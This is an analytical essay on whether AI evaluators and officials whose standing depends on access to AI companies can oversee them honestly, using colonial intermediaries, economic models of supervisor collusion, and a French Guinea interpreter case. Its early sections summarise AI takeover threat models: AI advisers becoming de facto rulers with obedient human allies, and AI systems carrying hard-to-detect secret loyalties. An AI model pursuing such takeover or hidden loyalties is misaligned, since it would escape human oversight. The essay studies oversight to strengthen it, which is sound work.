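# Can People Whose Status Depends on Access to AI Oversee It? Evidence from Colonial Intermediaries

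## The question, and earlier comparisons of AI with colonial rule

Oversight of artificial intelligence means checking AI systems, and the companies that build them, on behalf of people who cannot do it themselves. Overseers test models for dangerous abilities, audit safety procedures, and tell governments and the public what happens inside a company. Much of this work requires things only the company can supply, such as an unreleased model, internal records, or time with the staff who trained it.

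An AI company might lend a model to an evaluator at a small outside firm for three weeks of testing before release. The evaluator's income would depend on the company lending the next model too, and so would the conference invitations and calls from ministers' offices, because few other outsiders have seen the model. If the tests turn up something embarrassing, can the public rely on the evaluator's report? The same doubt applies to an official whose influence comes from being the ministry's contact with an AI company, and to a local firm that resells a foreign model while advising its own government on whether the model is safe.

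Colonial empires put many people in a similar position. Administrators who could not speak the local language governed through interpreters, trading companies bought goods through brokers, and governors ruled through chiefs whose titles they could revoke. These intermediaries gained income or rank from their role, and historians can often trace their whole careers, including what they hid and who caught them.

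No established field studies colonial intermediaries and AI oversight together. The comparison draws on imperial history, the economics of supervision and research on AI governance, and the links it makes between them are inferences.

An *intermediary*, or broker, is a person through whom two parties deal because they cannot or do not deal directly. *Access* is the ability to use, inspect or speak for a powerful party or system that others cannot reach on the same terms. The *represented group* is the people whose interests the intermediary has a duty to serve, such as the public for the evaluator or the villagers for a chief. *Divided loyalty* means having duties to, or benefiting from, two parties whose interests conflict.

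An intermediary is accountable *upward* to the powerful party and *downward* to the represented group. The evaluator is accountable upward each time the company decides whether to lend another model. Downward accountability is harder to arrange because the public seldom learns what the evaluator saw and cannot dismiss one who kept quiet. An *access-dependent overseer* has the job of checking a powerful party and would lose income, rank or influence if that party withdrew access. Such a person may be honest, but a frank report puts their access at risk in a way that a soft one does not.

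Writers on AI also use the word "intermediary" for software. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) imagines "Universal Intermediaries", AI agents that sit between people and their digital devices and carry out spoken requests. The paper warns that whoever shapes the behaviour of these agents would in effect govern their users, unless people could run the agents locally and under their own control. The colonial intermediaries were people with careers and families to protect, and the question of loyalty concerns their human counterparts. But an evaluator who studies a model through tools made by the company that built the model also has a software intermediary to worry about.

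### Whom an AI intermediary depends on

A person whose status comes from access to AI can depend on the company that owns the model, a government that grants access, or the AI system itself. People already depend on companies and governments in this way, but dependence on an AI that pursues its own aims is hypothetical.

Because an AI company owns its models, it can lend them, restrict them or take them back. Someone whose reputation rests on having seen the latest model soon has little to offer without it. Whole firms can be in this position too. Macquarie University's *Southeast Asia's costly AI bargain with US tech giants* (2026) describes the region's telecommunications conglomerates as intermediaries in its dealings with American technology companies.

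Owners sometimes refuse service at a critical moment. In *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled* (2026), a New York Times essay syndicated in DT Next, the historian William Dalrymple recalls that Elon Musk declined in 2022 to enable Starlink, a satellite internet network, near Russian-occupied Crimea. The refusal reportedly frustrated a Ukrainian naval drone operation. Starlink is not an AI model, but people who depend on one are in a similar position, because a distant owner can withhold a service they have built their plans around.

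Governments grant and withdraw access as well. In June 2025, as Dalrymple notes, the US Army made three senior executives, one each from Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. They held their rank from the state while working mainly for companies that sell to it or may wish to. This is divided loyalty as defined above, however the officers behave. The Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic shows how a government can also shut a company out. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic to permit use of its models for "all lawful purposes", but the company would not give up its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The president then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Any official or contractor who had built a career on bringing Anthropic's models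 into government would have lost much of that standing because of a dispute they had no part in.

For a person to depend on the AI itself, the system would need aims that its developers did not intend and some way to reward those who helped it. No one is known to owe a job or an income to an AI's own choice of whom to favour. In intermediate cases, humans still control the AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people with exclusive access to capabilities that would help them seize power. In these cases, an ordinary official would depend on whoever controlled the AI.

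A more mundane version concerns the software states use to make payments, verify identities and allocate resources. Bot Populi's *Digital governance stacks and the infrastructure of empires* argues that automating these tasks further concentrates decisions among a few technical managers, whether or not the automation achieves its stated goals. The software has no aims of its own, but those managers would owe their influence to it and lose that influence if it were replaced. Their dependence would therefore matter even if nobody bribed or threatened them.

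### Conquerors and their allies

Comparisons of AI with colonial conquest have mostly concerned the conquerors. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses the conquistadors as a counterexample to the claim that an AI could take over the world only if it began with, or quickly gained, more power than everyone else combined. Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and an army he led took the Aztec capital in 1521. Francisco Pizarro conquered the Inca empire with a similarly small force, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured a series of ports around the Indian Ocean.

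Kokotajlo attributes the invaders' success to a moderate lead in technology and to strategic and diplomatic skill that they had gained from earlier conquests and that their opponents had no chance to acquire. Readers objected that smallpox and other epidemics were the main reason the invaders won in the Americas. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat about times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three histories, and pointed out that disease played no part in Afonso's success. Whichever side is right about how much a small force can do unaided, all of these forces had help.

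A few months later, that observation became central to Kokotajlo's June 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, in which he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". In his account, a would-be ruler offers a better rallying point than rival claimants and defeats them one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and some rivals join without a fight. According to one comment under the transcript, native allies made up 98% of Cortés's army. Another adds that the Spanish at first spoke none of the local languages, worked through local elites, and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour.

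The 2020 post also contains the scenario closest to that of an intermediary who depends on an AI. Kokotajlo suggests imagining a conflict between humans and other humans who have AI advisers. The side with advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, with obedient humans suppressing the disobedient ones. These obedient humans are the ones whose loyalties matter for oversight. Kokotajlo treats them as a resource for the conqueror, which is reasonable in an argument about whether takeover is possible. The post does not discuss what they were promised or whether they could have stopped the takeover.

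Tlaxcala, a city-state east of the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, illustrates the ally's side of such a bargain. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the Tlaxcaltecs had resisted incorporation into the Aztec empire for decades. They and their Otomi neighbours fought Cortés when his expedition arrived in September 1519, and only afterwards joined it. They supplied the Spanish with tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a refuge, and knowledge of the terrain and local ways of fighting. After the war and for the rest of the century, they pressed for semi-autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" within New Spain. A commenter in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk adds that they enjoyed a favoured status and better treatment than other peoples. In return, they continued to supply soldiers for Spanish campaigns from Central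 America to what is now the southwestern United States.

The Tlaxcaltecs and the Spanish had different ideas of what they had agreed. As Carballo explains, a dominant city in central Mexico usually taxed its subjects and left their politics, religion and economy alone. Spain, however, was beginning to build an empire that it would control directly. The Tlaxcaltecs could therefore reasonably have expected to keep running their own affairs. By the time they learned otherwise, the power they might have used to counterbalance Spain had been destroyed. Carballo does not draw the parallel, but some of those who now bargain for early access to AI systems may be making the same mistake about their future position.

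Tlaxcala's later dealings with the Crown bear more directly on oversight. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian of mixed ancestry, sailed to Spain to present King Philip II with a history of Tlaxcala. The history was part of a wider effort to win some autonomy within an exploitative system by portraying the Tlaxcaltecs as steadfastly loyal. One illustration of the first meeting with Cortés, at a mountain pass, shows local people offering turkeys and other food, with the interpreter Malintzin standing between the parties. Other sources make clear that there was fighting. The Huamantla Map, a large history that Otomi artists painted later in the sixteenth century, also includes gifts, but beside them horsemen are beheading native people. People whose privileges depended on the king's goodwill gave him a version of events that left out the violence, and the omission is detectable because a different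 group left its own record. Reading this as an early case of a report shaped by dependence on access is an inference from Carballo's evidence. Carballo presents the history as a negotiating tactic, which it plainly was, and the two readings are compatible.

The Tlaxcaltecs did not betray their own people, and Carballo rejects the old charge of treason as a myth. Mesoamerica contained many peoples, several of them enemies, and Tlaxcala owed Tenochtitlan nothing. Tlaxcala's leaders served its interests fairly well in dreadful circumstances, but they did great harm to the peoples whom Spain went on to conquer, taken as a whole. We therefore have to say which group someone represents before we can judge whether their loyalty is divided. Overseers of AI often invoke "humanity", which is about as broad as a group can be, and someone who secures good terms for one country or one profession may sincerely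 believe that they have served humanity.

### Companies and extraction

A second comparison is with the chartered company rather than the conquistador. In *The AI Raj* (2025), Allison Stanger, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argues that technology companies are taking over public functions much as the English East India Company did. The Company's charter of 1600 let it trade, set up posts and defend its commercial interests. By 1677 it could mint coins for the Crown, and by 1765 it controlled tax collection in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, home to roughly 20 million people. In an excerpt published by (Roughly) Daily, Stanger sees the same expansion of power, over months instead of decades, in the "Department of Government Efficiency", the US cost-cutting body that Musk led. Its staff began with access to federal payment systems and reportedly gained the ability to alter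 government databases within weeks.

Stanger argues that oversight is weak because it is slow. A congressional inquiry takes months or years, while a company can change its software overnight. Stanger favours the approach Taiwan has taken with Pol.is, an online platform through which thousands of citizens take part directly in making policy. Pol.is reduces the public's reliance on intermediaries, who may be unreliable, but it does little when someone has to go inside a company to find the facts. Working faster would not make an inspector's report more reliable if the inspector had a stake in keeping the company's goodwill.

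Dalrymple's essay comes nearer to the problem of loyalty. By 1803 the East India Company had an army of about 200,000 men, twice the size of the British one, and answered only to its shareholders. When the Company ran out of money in 1772 and asked for a rescue, around 40% of the members of the House of Commons held its stock. Talking Points Memo similarly compares technology fortunes with those of the "nabobs", Company men who came home rich enough to buy seats in Parliament. Dalrymple concludes that states can master corporations, as Britain did when it nationalised the Company's possessions in 1858, and that the instruments for doing so still exist. He says governments lack "the political nerve to use them", as quoted by Common Dreams. The shareholdings suggest that financial interest also explains some of Britain's delay. But the essay is about corporate power over a parent state, and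 the people it describes as having conflicts of interest are legislators and directors in Britain, so it offers little on the people through whom the Company dealt with India.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020), in *Decolonial AI*, focus instead on the people who supply AI's labour and data or live with its results. They group the harms under algorithmic oppression, exploitation and dispossession. Their examples include the "ghost workers" who label training data for very low pay, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which tested its election tools in Nigeria and Kenya, partly because data protection was weaker there, before planned use in the United States and Britain. They also ask whose values AI guidelines reflect, given how few of them come from Africa, Latin America or Central Asia.

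The paper contrasts metropoles, the centres of power, with peripheries, but warns that this contrast can oversimplify. It also names "speaking for the oppressed" as a pitfall, a warning about representation that concerns scholars and activists more than brokers. One example implies an intermediary. Mohamed and colleagues cite a 2017 prediction that most developing countries would have to negotiate with whichever country supplied their AI software, China or the United States, and become its economic dependents. A minister or official would have to conduct those negotiations, and could fail to get a contract. The paper discusses the country's loss of agency but not the negotiator's position. Two of its three authors worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, when they wrote it, so working for an AI company did not prevent them from publishing criticism of the industry's power, though criticising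 an industry in general is less risky than publishing an unfavourable finding about one's employer's next product.

### Writing on the people in between

The historian Quinn Slobodian criticises the literature comparing AI with empire for neglecting intermediaries. In The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*, Slobodian surveys recent books that describe AI and the internet as empires, including Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) and Rachel Adams's *The New Empire of AI* (2025). Slobodian argues that many of them divide the world into colonisers and colonised and picture empire as seamless central command. Actual empires saved resources by ruling through local authorities, an arrangement known as indirect rule, and by trading through compradors, local middlemen who found the goods that the foreigners wanted. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who developed the idea of "data colonialism", do mention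 a "go-between" who interpreted for the invaders for fear of something worse. Slobodian replies that colonial rule was organised around co-opting local people throughout, not just at the start of the plunder.

The two accounts imply different remedies. An interpreter who serves out of fear needs protection, while a comprador who serves for profit needs to be checked by a rival or an auditor. Slobodian does not pursue the point. The essay's "Digital Compradors" section discusses the exchange of goods and the real pleasures that people get from their devices, but names no comprador of the AI industry.

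Slobodian points out that more than half of Americans have money in the stock market, directly or through pensions and retirement funds, and that technology companies are among the market's most important parts. He calls people in this position "digital creoles", at once exploited and beneficiaries. If he is right, the people an overseer represents have divided loyalties too, which complicates any account of oversight. Savers whose retirement depends on AI shares may not welcome a finding that lowers the price, so making the overseer answer to them would not guarantee candour.

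Writers outside the United States have more readily identified present-day intermediaries. In the essay *Alagados*, Noronha (2026), a Brazilian government economist, warns that countries such as Brazil could become an "algorithmic colony" which exports data, energy and cheap labour and imports systems of decision and command. Noronha criticises local elites for profiting as intermediaries in this dependence, and argues that access by itself solves almost nothing, since a country can use the most advanced technology of its time and still have no say in its direction. The article from Macquarie University similarly argues that Southeast Asia gets 6 to 18 months of free app access from the bargain, while conglomerates with their own monopolistic ambitions act as intermediaries.

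These charges are against people who profit from a trade and want it to continue. An overseer who depends on access to AI has that motive and also a duty to report on the party that supplies the access. Slobodian gives the fullest account of compradors among these writers but does not examine this combination.

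## Why dependence on access distorts an overseer's reports

Since the 1980s, economists have studied supervisors who can profit from the people they supervise, usually with a firm in mind. Tirole (1985; journal version 1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions within an organisation can greatly affect its efficiency, because they may reduce supervisors' effort and the flow of information through the hierarchy. The paper's main subject was *collusion*, which here means an open or tacit agreement in which an overseer hides what it knows in return for a benefit from the party it oversees.

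### Tirole's model

The model has three parties. A *principal* owns a business but cannot watch the work. An *agent*, which in economics means anyone who acts on another's behalf, does the work. A *supervisor* watches the agent and reports to the principal.

Output depends on the agent's effort and on whether the job is easy or difficult. The agent knows how difficult the job is, but the principal sees only the output. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of this difficulty and sometimes finds nothing. The supervisor can hide proof but cannot forge it, so the principal cannot tell whether a report of having found nothing is true.

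An agent with an easy job can work slowly and pretend that the job is difficult. To discourage this, the principal lets agents with easy jobs keep some extra benefit, which economists call an information rent. With proof that the job is easy, the principal could stop paying the rent, so the agent is willing to pay the supervisor up to the rent's full value to stay silent. An agent with a difficult job wants the principal to see proof that it is difficult, and nobody has a reason to suppress that proof. The supervisor is therefore tempted to hide only evidence that would hurt the agent. Similarly, an AI company would be happy for an evaluator to publish the tests that its model passed.

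Suppose the agent's rent is 20. If the supervisor earns the same salary whatever the report contains, a small bribe can buy silence, and the agent could pay up to 20. The principal can prevent this by paying the supervisor at least 20 for proof that the job was easy. The agent then cannot profitably outbid the principal.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor dislikes risk, and the reward for honest reporting depends on whether a search happens to succeed, so the principal has to pay extra to make up for the uncertain income. The principal can save part of this cost by asking for less output from agents whose jobs appear difficult, which shrinks the rent an agent with an easy job can gain by pretending it is hard. The business then produces less than it could, even though nobody in it takes a bribe.

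In Tirole's model, the agent pays the supervisor to hide a finding. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second kind of collusion, in which the agent pays earlier and the supervisor stops monitoring. It shows that the principal can ignore this second kind if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Testing a frontier model thoroughly is expensive, so this kind of collusion deserves attention in AI oversight. An evaluator who agrees to skip a difficult test has no finding to hide, so a later search of the files would turn up nothing incriminating. Rules against suppressing results would not catch this evaluator, but a list of compulsory tests might.

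In the case of AI, the company is the agent, the outside evaluator is the supervisor and the public is the principal. Tirole's model fits this case poorly in one important respect. His principal writes the contracts for both the agent and the supervisor, and can outbid the agent whenever that is worthwhile. The public usually has no contract with the evaluator, and the company controls access to the next model, which is what the evaluator most wants.

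Access is also convenient to use as a bribe. Courts won't enforce a corrupt bargain, so Tirole had to assume that the supervisor and the agent could trust each other to keep theirs. A company that lends models one at a time needs less trust, because it can read each report before deciding on the next loan. Even if the company offers nothing and doesn't intend to influence anyone, an evaluator who guesses that a harsh report would end the relationship may soften it. The public then receives the same misleading report as it would under collusion, even though there was no agreement.

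### When an overseer would report a fault

A cruder rule than Tirole's, simplified for the comparison with colonial intermediaries, is enough to describe this overseer's choice. An overseer who has found a fault reports it if

r + dF ≥ qA

where r is the reward for reporting, d is the chance that someone discovers the overseer's silence, F is the penalty for silence, q is the chance that reporting costs the overseer access, and A is the value of that access. Reporting brings in r and on average costs qA. Silence on average costs dF. The overseer compares r − qA with −dF, and moving the terms around gives the inequality.

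Suppose r is 5, F is 200 and A is 100, in the same arbitrary unit of money or advantage, while d is 0.1 and q is 0.5. The left side is then 5 + 20 = 25 and the right side is 50, so the overseer keeps quiet. Either of two changes would lead the same overseer to report, with no improvement in character. If the chance of discovery rises to 0.3, the left side becomes 65. If instead access is worth only 40, the left side stays at 25 and the right side falls to 20.

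Each term corresponds to a kind of remedy. For each term, the table gives the threshold value at which changing that term alone would lead this overseer to report.

| Term | Starting value | Value needed | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| r, reward for reporting | 5 | 30 or more | Bounties, promotion or professional credit for findings |
| d, chance that silence is discovered | 0.1 | 0.225 or more | A second channel of information |
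| F, penalty for silence | 200 | 450 or more | Fines, forfeited bonds, loss of a licence |
| q, chance that reporting costs access | 0.5 | 0.25 or less | A legal right of access, or an overseer whom the company cannot replace |
| A, value of access | 100 | 50 or less | Other sources of income and standing, fixed terms of office |

A *second channel* is a source of information about the same events that bypasses the intermediary, such as a second interpreter in the room or an employee inside the company who can write directly to a regulator. It matters more than its single line in the table suggests, because the chance of discovery, d, is multiplied by the penalty, F. If the chance of discovery were 1 in 100, the penalty would have to reach 4,500 to deter this overseer, and few individuals have that much to lose. Severe punishments therefore achieve little when nobody is in a position to catch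 dishonest overseers.

The terms also vary with the fault. A fault that is likely to cause a public accident is hard to keep quiet, so d is high and even a timid overseer may prefer to report it. Other faults would cause harm that is slow, spread over many people, or hard to trace to the model. For these, d may be close to zero, so silence is safest for the overseer when the public is least able to discover the fault.

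The overseer's belief is what matters for q, and it may be wrong. If evaluators expect a company to punish critics, they may all stay quiet even though it has never done so. One visible case of retaliation may silence many people who were not involved, and one visible case of a company renewing a harsh critic's access may make others somewhat more willing to criticize it. A company's private assurance that it welcomes criticism is worth less, because a company that punishes critics could easily say the same.

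A valuable post can sometimes encourage honesty. Suppose that an overseer who is caught hiding a fault loses access as well as incurring the penalty. The condition for reporting becomes r + d(F + A) ≥ qA, which is the same as r + dF ≥ (q − d)A. With the starting numbers, the overseer still stays silent, at 35 against 50. But if hiding a fault were more likely to lose the overseer the post than reporting it (d > q), a more valuable post would make honesty more attractive. This is one reason for governments to pay inspectors well. It works only if whoever can take the post away wants the truth, and a company that controls an overseer's access usually does not.

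### What a clean report is worth

A reader who sees only the published report can conclude little from the absence of bad news if few overseers would have reported a fault if there had been one.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 AI models have a serious fault, so a given model has a 30% chance of being faulty before any inspection. Assume that overseers always notice a fault and never invent one, and that 60% of them would report a fault. Then 180 of the faulty models get a bad report, while the other 120 get a clean one, as do the 700 sound models. Of the 820 models with clean reports, 120 are faulty, which is about 15%. A clean report is therefore useful, because it roughly halves the chance that a model is faulty.

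If only 10% of overseers would report a fault, 270 of the 300 faulty models get a clean report. About 28% of the 970 clean reports are then wrong. The risk of a fault was 30% before the inspection, so the public learns almost nothing from a clean report, even though everyone involved may have done weeks of competent work.

These figures come from Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of a fault after a clean report as 0.3(1 − s) / [0.3(1 − s) + 0.7], where s is the share of overseers who would report a fault. Missing faults lowers s just as hiding them does. If overseers noticed only 80% of faults and reported 60% of those, s would be 48% and a clean report would leave an 18% chance of a fault. For a given s, that chance is the same whether faults go unreported because of incompetence, fear or the kind of bargain that Bac and Kucuksenel describe, in which the overseer stops looking.

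A report of a fault, by contrast, is conclusive in this example, even from a group in which 90% would have stayed silent, because no overseer invents faults. Criticism from an access-dependent overseer therefore deserves close attention, particularly when making it harmed the overseer's interests, and praise from the same person deserves much less.

Adding overseers helps less than one might expect. Suppose five overseers independently inspect the same model, and each has a 10% chance of reporting a fault if there is one. If all five give it a clean report, the chance of a fault is still about 20%. A clean report from a single overseer with a 60% chance of reporting is stronger evidence that the model has no fault, and it would take nine of the timid overseers to match it. This calculation overstates the value of extra overseers because it treats their decisions as independent. If they all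 depend on the same company and fear the same reaction, they will tend to stay silent about the same faults, so the ninth clean report will add very little evidence.

### How candid overseers disappear

So far we have treated the share of candid overseers as fixed, but dependence on access can reduce it over time even if no overseer changes their behaviour. If overseers who report faults sometimes lose access and overseers who keep quiet never do, those who remain will be more compliant on average than the original group.

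Suppose that 60 of 100 overseers are candid and would report any fault, while the other 40 are compliant and would report none. In each round, every overseer inspects one model, which has a 30% chance of a fault, and half of those who report a fault lose their access. Each round therefore removes, on average, 15% of the candid overseers and none of the compliant ones. After five rounds, about 27 candid overseers remain, and their share has fallen from 60% to 40%. After ten rounds, it is about 23%. The chance that a model with a clean report has a fault rises from about 15% in the first round to about 25% after ten rounds. This happens only because candid overseers lose access more often, not because anyone has taken a bribe, changed their mind or become more afraid.

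Newcomers slow the decline. If someone from the original mix of people fills each vacancy, the candid share after ten rounds is 32% instead of 23%. It still falls, because candid newcomers are as likely to lose their places as the candid evaluators before them. If the company chooses the replacements, the decline may be faster, even if its staff act in good faith. They may prefer to work again with evaluators they found reasonable and easy to deal with, and never notice that these are the ones who found little to complain about.

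Selection makes an evaluator's experience harder to interpret. An evaluator who has worked with the same company for ten years has probably learned a great deal about its models, but may also have lasted that long by not annoying it. We can't tell these apart from the length of the relationship. It is more useful to know whether any of the evaluator's reports damaged the company, and whether the evaluator kept access afterwards.

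Ethics training will do little about this, because the process removes the people who need it least. A more direct remedy is to stop the inspected party from choosing its inspector, as an experiment with environmental auditors in India did. That lowers q for current overseers and stops the company from filtering their successors. A guaranteed salary for former overseers would protect those who lost access, but the public would still rely on an increasingly compliant group of overseers.

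### Three ways to keep a broker in place

Sociologists have asked why people continue to deal through brokers. Once a broker has introduced two parties, they can often manage without one, and while they still need the broker, each has reason to suspect the broker of favouring the other. *Stabilizing Brokerage* (2011), by Katherine Stovel, Benjamin Golub and Eva Meyersson Milgrom, describes brokerage as fragile and identifies three mechanisms that can stabilise it: social isolation, broker capture and organisational grafting. In their account, each mechanism depends on supporting institutions. The applications to oversight below are inferences.

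A socially isolated broker belongs to neither side. Rulers have often given confidential posts to foreigners or eunuchs, who had no local family to enrich and no faction to lead. Isolation removes some causes of divided loyalty, but it can leave the broker with nothing except the post, which makes A in the inequality very large. An evaluator who has given up a university position and other clients to be independent may depend heavily on the one company that provides the work.

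Under broker capture, the broker is openly or effectively tied to one side. This can be stable, because both parties know which side that is. A house buyer can deal sensibly with the seller's estate agent by discounting the agent's enthusiasm. Capture is much worse for oversight, where the represented group needs someone to bring it unwelcome facts. It corresponds to the case in which 10% of overseers would report a fault. A captured overseer may keep the post for decades, so the fact that an arrangement has lasted doesn't show that it protects the public.

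Organisational grafting attaches the broker's personal connections to a formal organisation. For example, a hospital might employ a nurse from an immigrant community to deal with patients who distrust the other staff. The nurse keeps their connections to the community but also has a salary, a manager and professional rules. The equivalent for an AI evaluator would be a post in a public inspectorate with its own legal right to examine models. The salary would lower A, the legal right would lower q, and colleagues with access to the same material would raise d. Stovel, Golub and Meyersson Milgrom suggest that grafting may be the most stable and effective of the three mechanisms, but also the one that requires the most from institutions. For AI evaluators, it would require a country to have a capable inspectorate already.

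*Medieval Matching Markets*, by Boerner and Quint, describes such institutions in premodern European towns, which set rules for brokers. Brokers typically could not trade on their own account, and the rules limited what information they could disclose. They had to serve rich and poor, foreigners and locals, for a fee set in advance, most often a fixed amount per unit of goods or a fixed fraction of the price.

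The ban on private trading removed an obvious conflict of interest, and the fixed fee made it harder for a wealthy merchant to buy special treatment legally. But brokers still had a stake in the outcome. A broker who earned a fraction of the price did better when the price was high, and any broker paid per transaction wanted the transaction to go ahead. Similarly, an AI evaluator whose fee is the same whatever the verdict is not paid directly for approval, but still has an interest in being hired for the next evaluation. The towns could also check a broker more easily than the public can check an evaluator, because a merchant who bought spoiled cloth would soon find out, whereas a hidden fault in an AI model may go unnoticed for years.

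### Sincere agreement and other limits of the model

The inequality describes an overseer who sees a fault and calculates whether to report it. Many overseers who end up agreeing with the company never make that calculation. After two years of working alongside its engineers, an evaluator may have learned to think as they do, come to like them, and adopted their view of which faults are serious. If this evaluator reports no faults, the report is sincere, and neither a reward for reporting nor a penalty for silence will change it, because the evaluator does not believe there is anything to report.

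The evaluator may also be right. People with access learn things that outside critics do not know, such as that an alarming result came from a badly designed test. A change of view after gaining access is therefore weak evidence of corruption. Working notes are better evidence, if anyone can obtain them, because a bribed overseer's notes record a fault that the report omits, while a persuaded overseer's notes agree with the report. If overseers quickly become critical once their access ends, they were probably holding something back, although resentment at losing the position could also explain the change.

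Bribery and persuasion need partly different remedies. Rotating overseers limits how long each one has to absorb a company's outlook, but it also removes them just as they begin to understand its systems. Evaluators can write down what would count as a serious fault before they see the results, which makes it harder to lower the standard afterwards. A second channel for the raw results helps in both cases, because whoever receives them can notice a fault regardless of why the overseer left it out.

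People also differ in how much dishonesty troubles them. Vafai (2017) studies how human morals and corrupt activities affect the design of institutions. In the simplified inequality, conscience would be another term on the left-hand side. An overseer for whom hiding a fault felt as bad as losing 25 units would report it even under the original rewards and penalties. Such differences could explain why some people in a group report and others in identical circumstances do not. They also make selection more worrying, because the overseers with the strongest consciences are the first to lose access.

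Loyalty to friends may also distort an overseer's reports. Amirali (2025), in *Brokerage in Markets*, studied two types of broker in a liberalised agricultural market, one of them closely tied to his clients by mutual dependence. These relationships mixed calculation with affection, and Amirali treats the resulting moral ambiguity as something that made exchange possible. The same may be true of oversight. An evaluator who is on good terms with a company's safety staff may hear about problems that formal requests would have missed, and may then be reluctant to embarrass the people who mentioned them.

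## An interpreter in French Guinea, 1897–1905

In November 1904, Ernest Noirot, a French colonial official, wrote to the governor of French Guinea about his interpreter, Boubou Penda, who had been with him for 19 years. "His affection toward me blends with his interests", Noirot wrote. He seems to have meant this as a recommendation, but within about a year the governor was quoting the letter as proof that Boubou controlled Noirot.

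*Interpreting Colonial Power in French Guinea* (Osborn 2006) traces the careers of Boubou and Noirot through official files in Guinea and France and Noirot's private papers. French officials and most people in the region needed intermediaries like Boubou to deal with each other. Noirot was responsible for checking Boubou, and the governor for checking Noirot. Neither did so effectively until 1905, although people had been complaining about Boubou since 1898.

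### From servant to second-in-command

Noirot first visited the Futa-Jallon, a Muslim state in the highlands of present-day Guinea, with a French mission in 1881. He joined the colonial service five years later and held posts in Senegal, where he hired Boubou as a house servant. Noirot always said that Boubou was of noble birth, but almost everyone else believed the opposite. Osborn thinks they were probably right, because usually only slaves, former slaves and their descendants would work for the French. Boubou soon took part in official business, and in 1889 he signed a treaty that Noirot had drawn up with local chiefs.

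Two branches of the Futa's ruling family took turns holding the office of almamy, or ruler, for two years each. In 1896 the almamy refused to step down, and Oumarou Bademba, from the other branch, asked the French for help. The French installed him and declared the Futa a protectorate. Noirot arrived in 1897 as the first French resident, the official who supervised the almamy, and brought Boubou as his interpreter.

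Noirot told French and African audiences that Boubou's words were Noirot's own, and that he expected people to obey Boubou's orders as they would the resident's. A chief who doubted an order could then hardly ask whether it came from Noirot without seeming to defy him. Georges Hubert, who later became resident, testified that when he arrived, everyone warned him that nobody could get on with Noirot without also getting on with Boubou.

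In 1898 Noirot invoked the rule of rotation against Bademba and secured the office for Baba Alimou, a weak and probably ineligible candidate. Osborn suggests Noirot wanted an almamy who owed his position to France and would be easier to direct. Bademba gave investigators a different explanation in 1905. He said he had welcomed Boubou with gifts, including money and a woman named Talla, whom Boubou married. Boubou then demanded to marry Satourou, a rich noblewoman who was engaged to Bademba's son. When Bademba refused, Boubou threatened to have him deposed. The son married Satourou and paid Boubou 300 francs to stay away, but Boubou took the money, abducted and raped Satourou, and held her for four days at the French post.

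Baba Alimou listed the gifts he had given Boubou to support his own bid for the office. His account and Bademba's are compatible with Osborn's, because if Noirot already wanted a weaker ruler, Boubou would have needed little influence to sway the decision.

Other witnesses said villagers had to pay their respects to Boubou in cattle, grain, cloth, gold and even slaves. Alioune Salifou, who also worked as an interpreter in the late 1890s, said he saw Boubou count a treasure of two sacks of gold dust and gold pieces. Salifou added that Boubou had many slaves to farm for him and look after his herds, none of which he could have bought on a salary of 30 francs a month. The son's payment alone equaled ten months of that salary. By 1901 Boubou's official pay had risen to 1,320 francs a year, or 110 francs a month. That was high for an African employee but still small compared with his wealth, so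 nearly all the value of the post came from access to Noirot.

### Complaints that went nowhere

In December 1898 about twenty African soldiers in French service threatened Boubou on the road because he had told Noirot that they had stolen alcohol. They attacked him at the French post the next day, and Noirot joined the fight to protect him. The other Europeans were embarrassed that a French resident had brawled in the courtyard, and a small committee of officials collected testimony about it.

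Ousmane Sissoko, a blacksmith and jeweller, told the committee that Boubou had taken rings from Sissoko's brother in the market and beaten him, then struck Sissoko when he protested. Boubou's stated reason was that he mocked all Bambara, the brothers' ethnic group. A day later he gave Sissoko one franc, and Sissoko could not tell whether it was for a ring or for earlier work that Boubou had not paid for. This was a first-hand complaint of theft and assault, made within about two years of Boubou's arrival. Osborn found no sign that it troubled the committee, which was investigating a Frenchman's undignified conduct and had little reason to consider the blacksmith's losses as part of that.

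The next complaint came from a French official, a clerk named Rauch who was posted to the Futa. In September 1899 he wrote to Noirot that a village chief had shown him a letter delivered by Boubou. It contained an order, supposedly from Noirot, for the village to give Boubou a number of goats. When Rauch questioned him, Boubou insisted that the order was genuine and told Rauch to enforce it. Rauch assured Noirot that he had known at once that Noirot could not have given the order, and called the demand theft.

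Noirot could have settled the matter by saying whether he had written the letter. Instead, according to Pierre Francon, another Frenchman in the colony, Noirot told Rauch that Boubou had the same title as Rauch and that Rauch must not attack Boubou's reputation. Francon added that everyone knew afterwards how much Noirot hated Rauch. Francon was speaking in 1905 and may have exaggerated, but Rauch's own letter survives in Noirot's personnel file.

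The previous section's inequality has separate terms for the chance of discovery and the penalty, and Rauch's experience shows why both matter. Boubou was easy to catch because the chief handed over the letter. But only Noirot could punish him, and Noirot instead punished Rauch, who had reported the theft. Anyone in the Futa who was thinking of complaining could see what had happened to Rauch.

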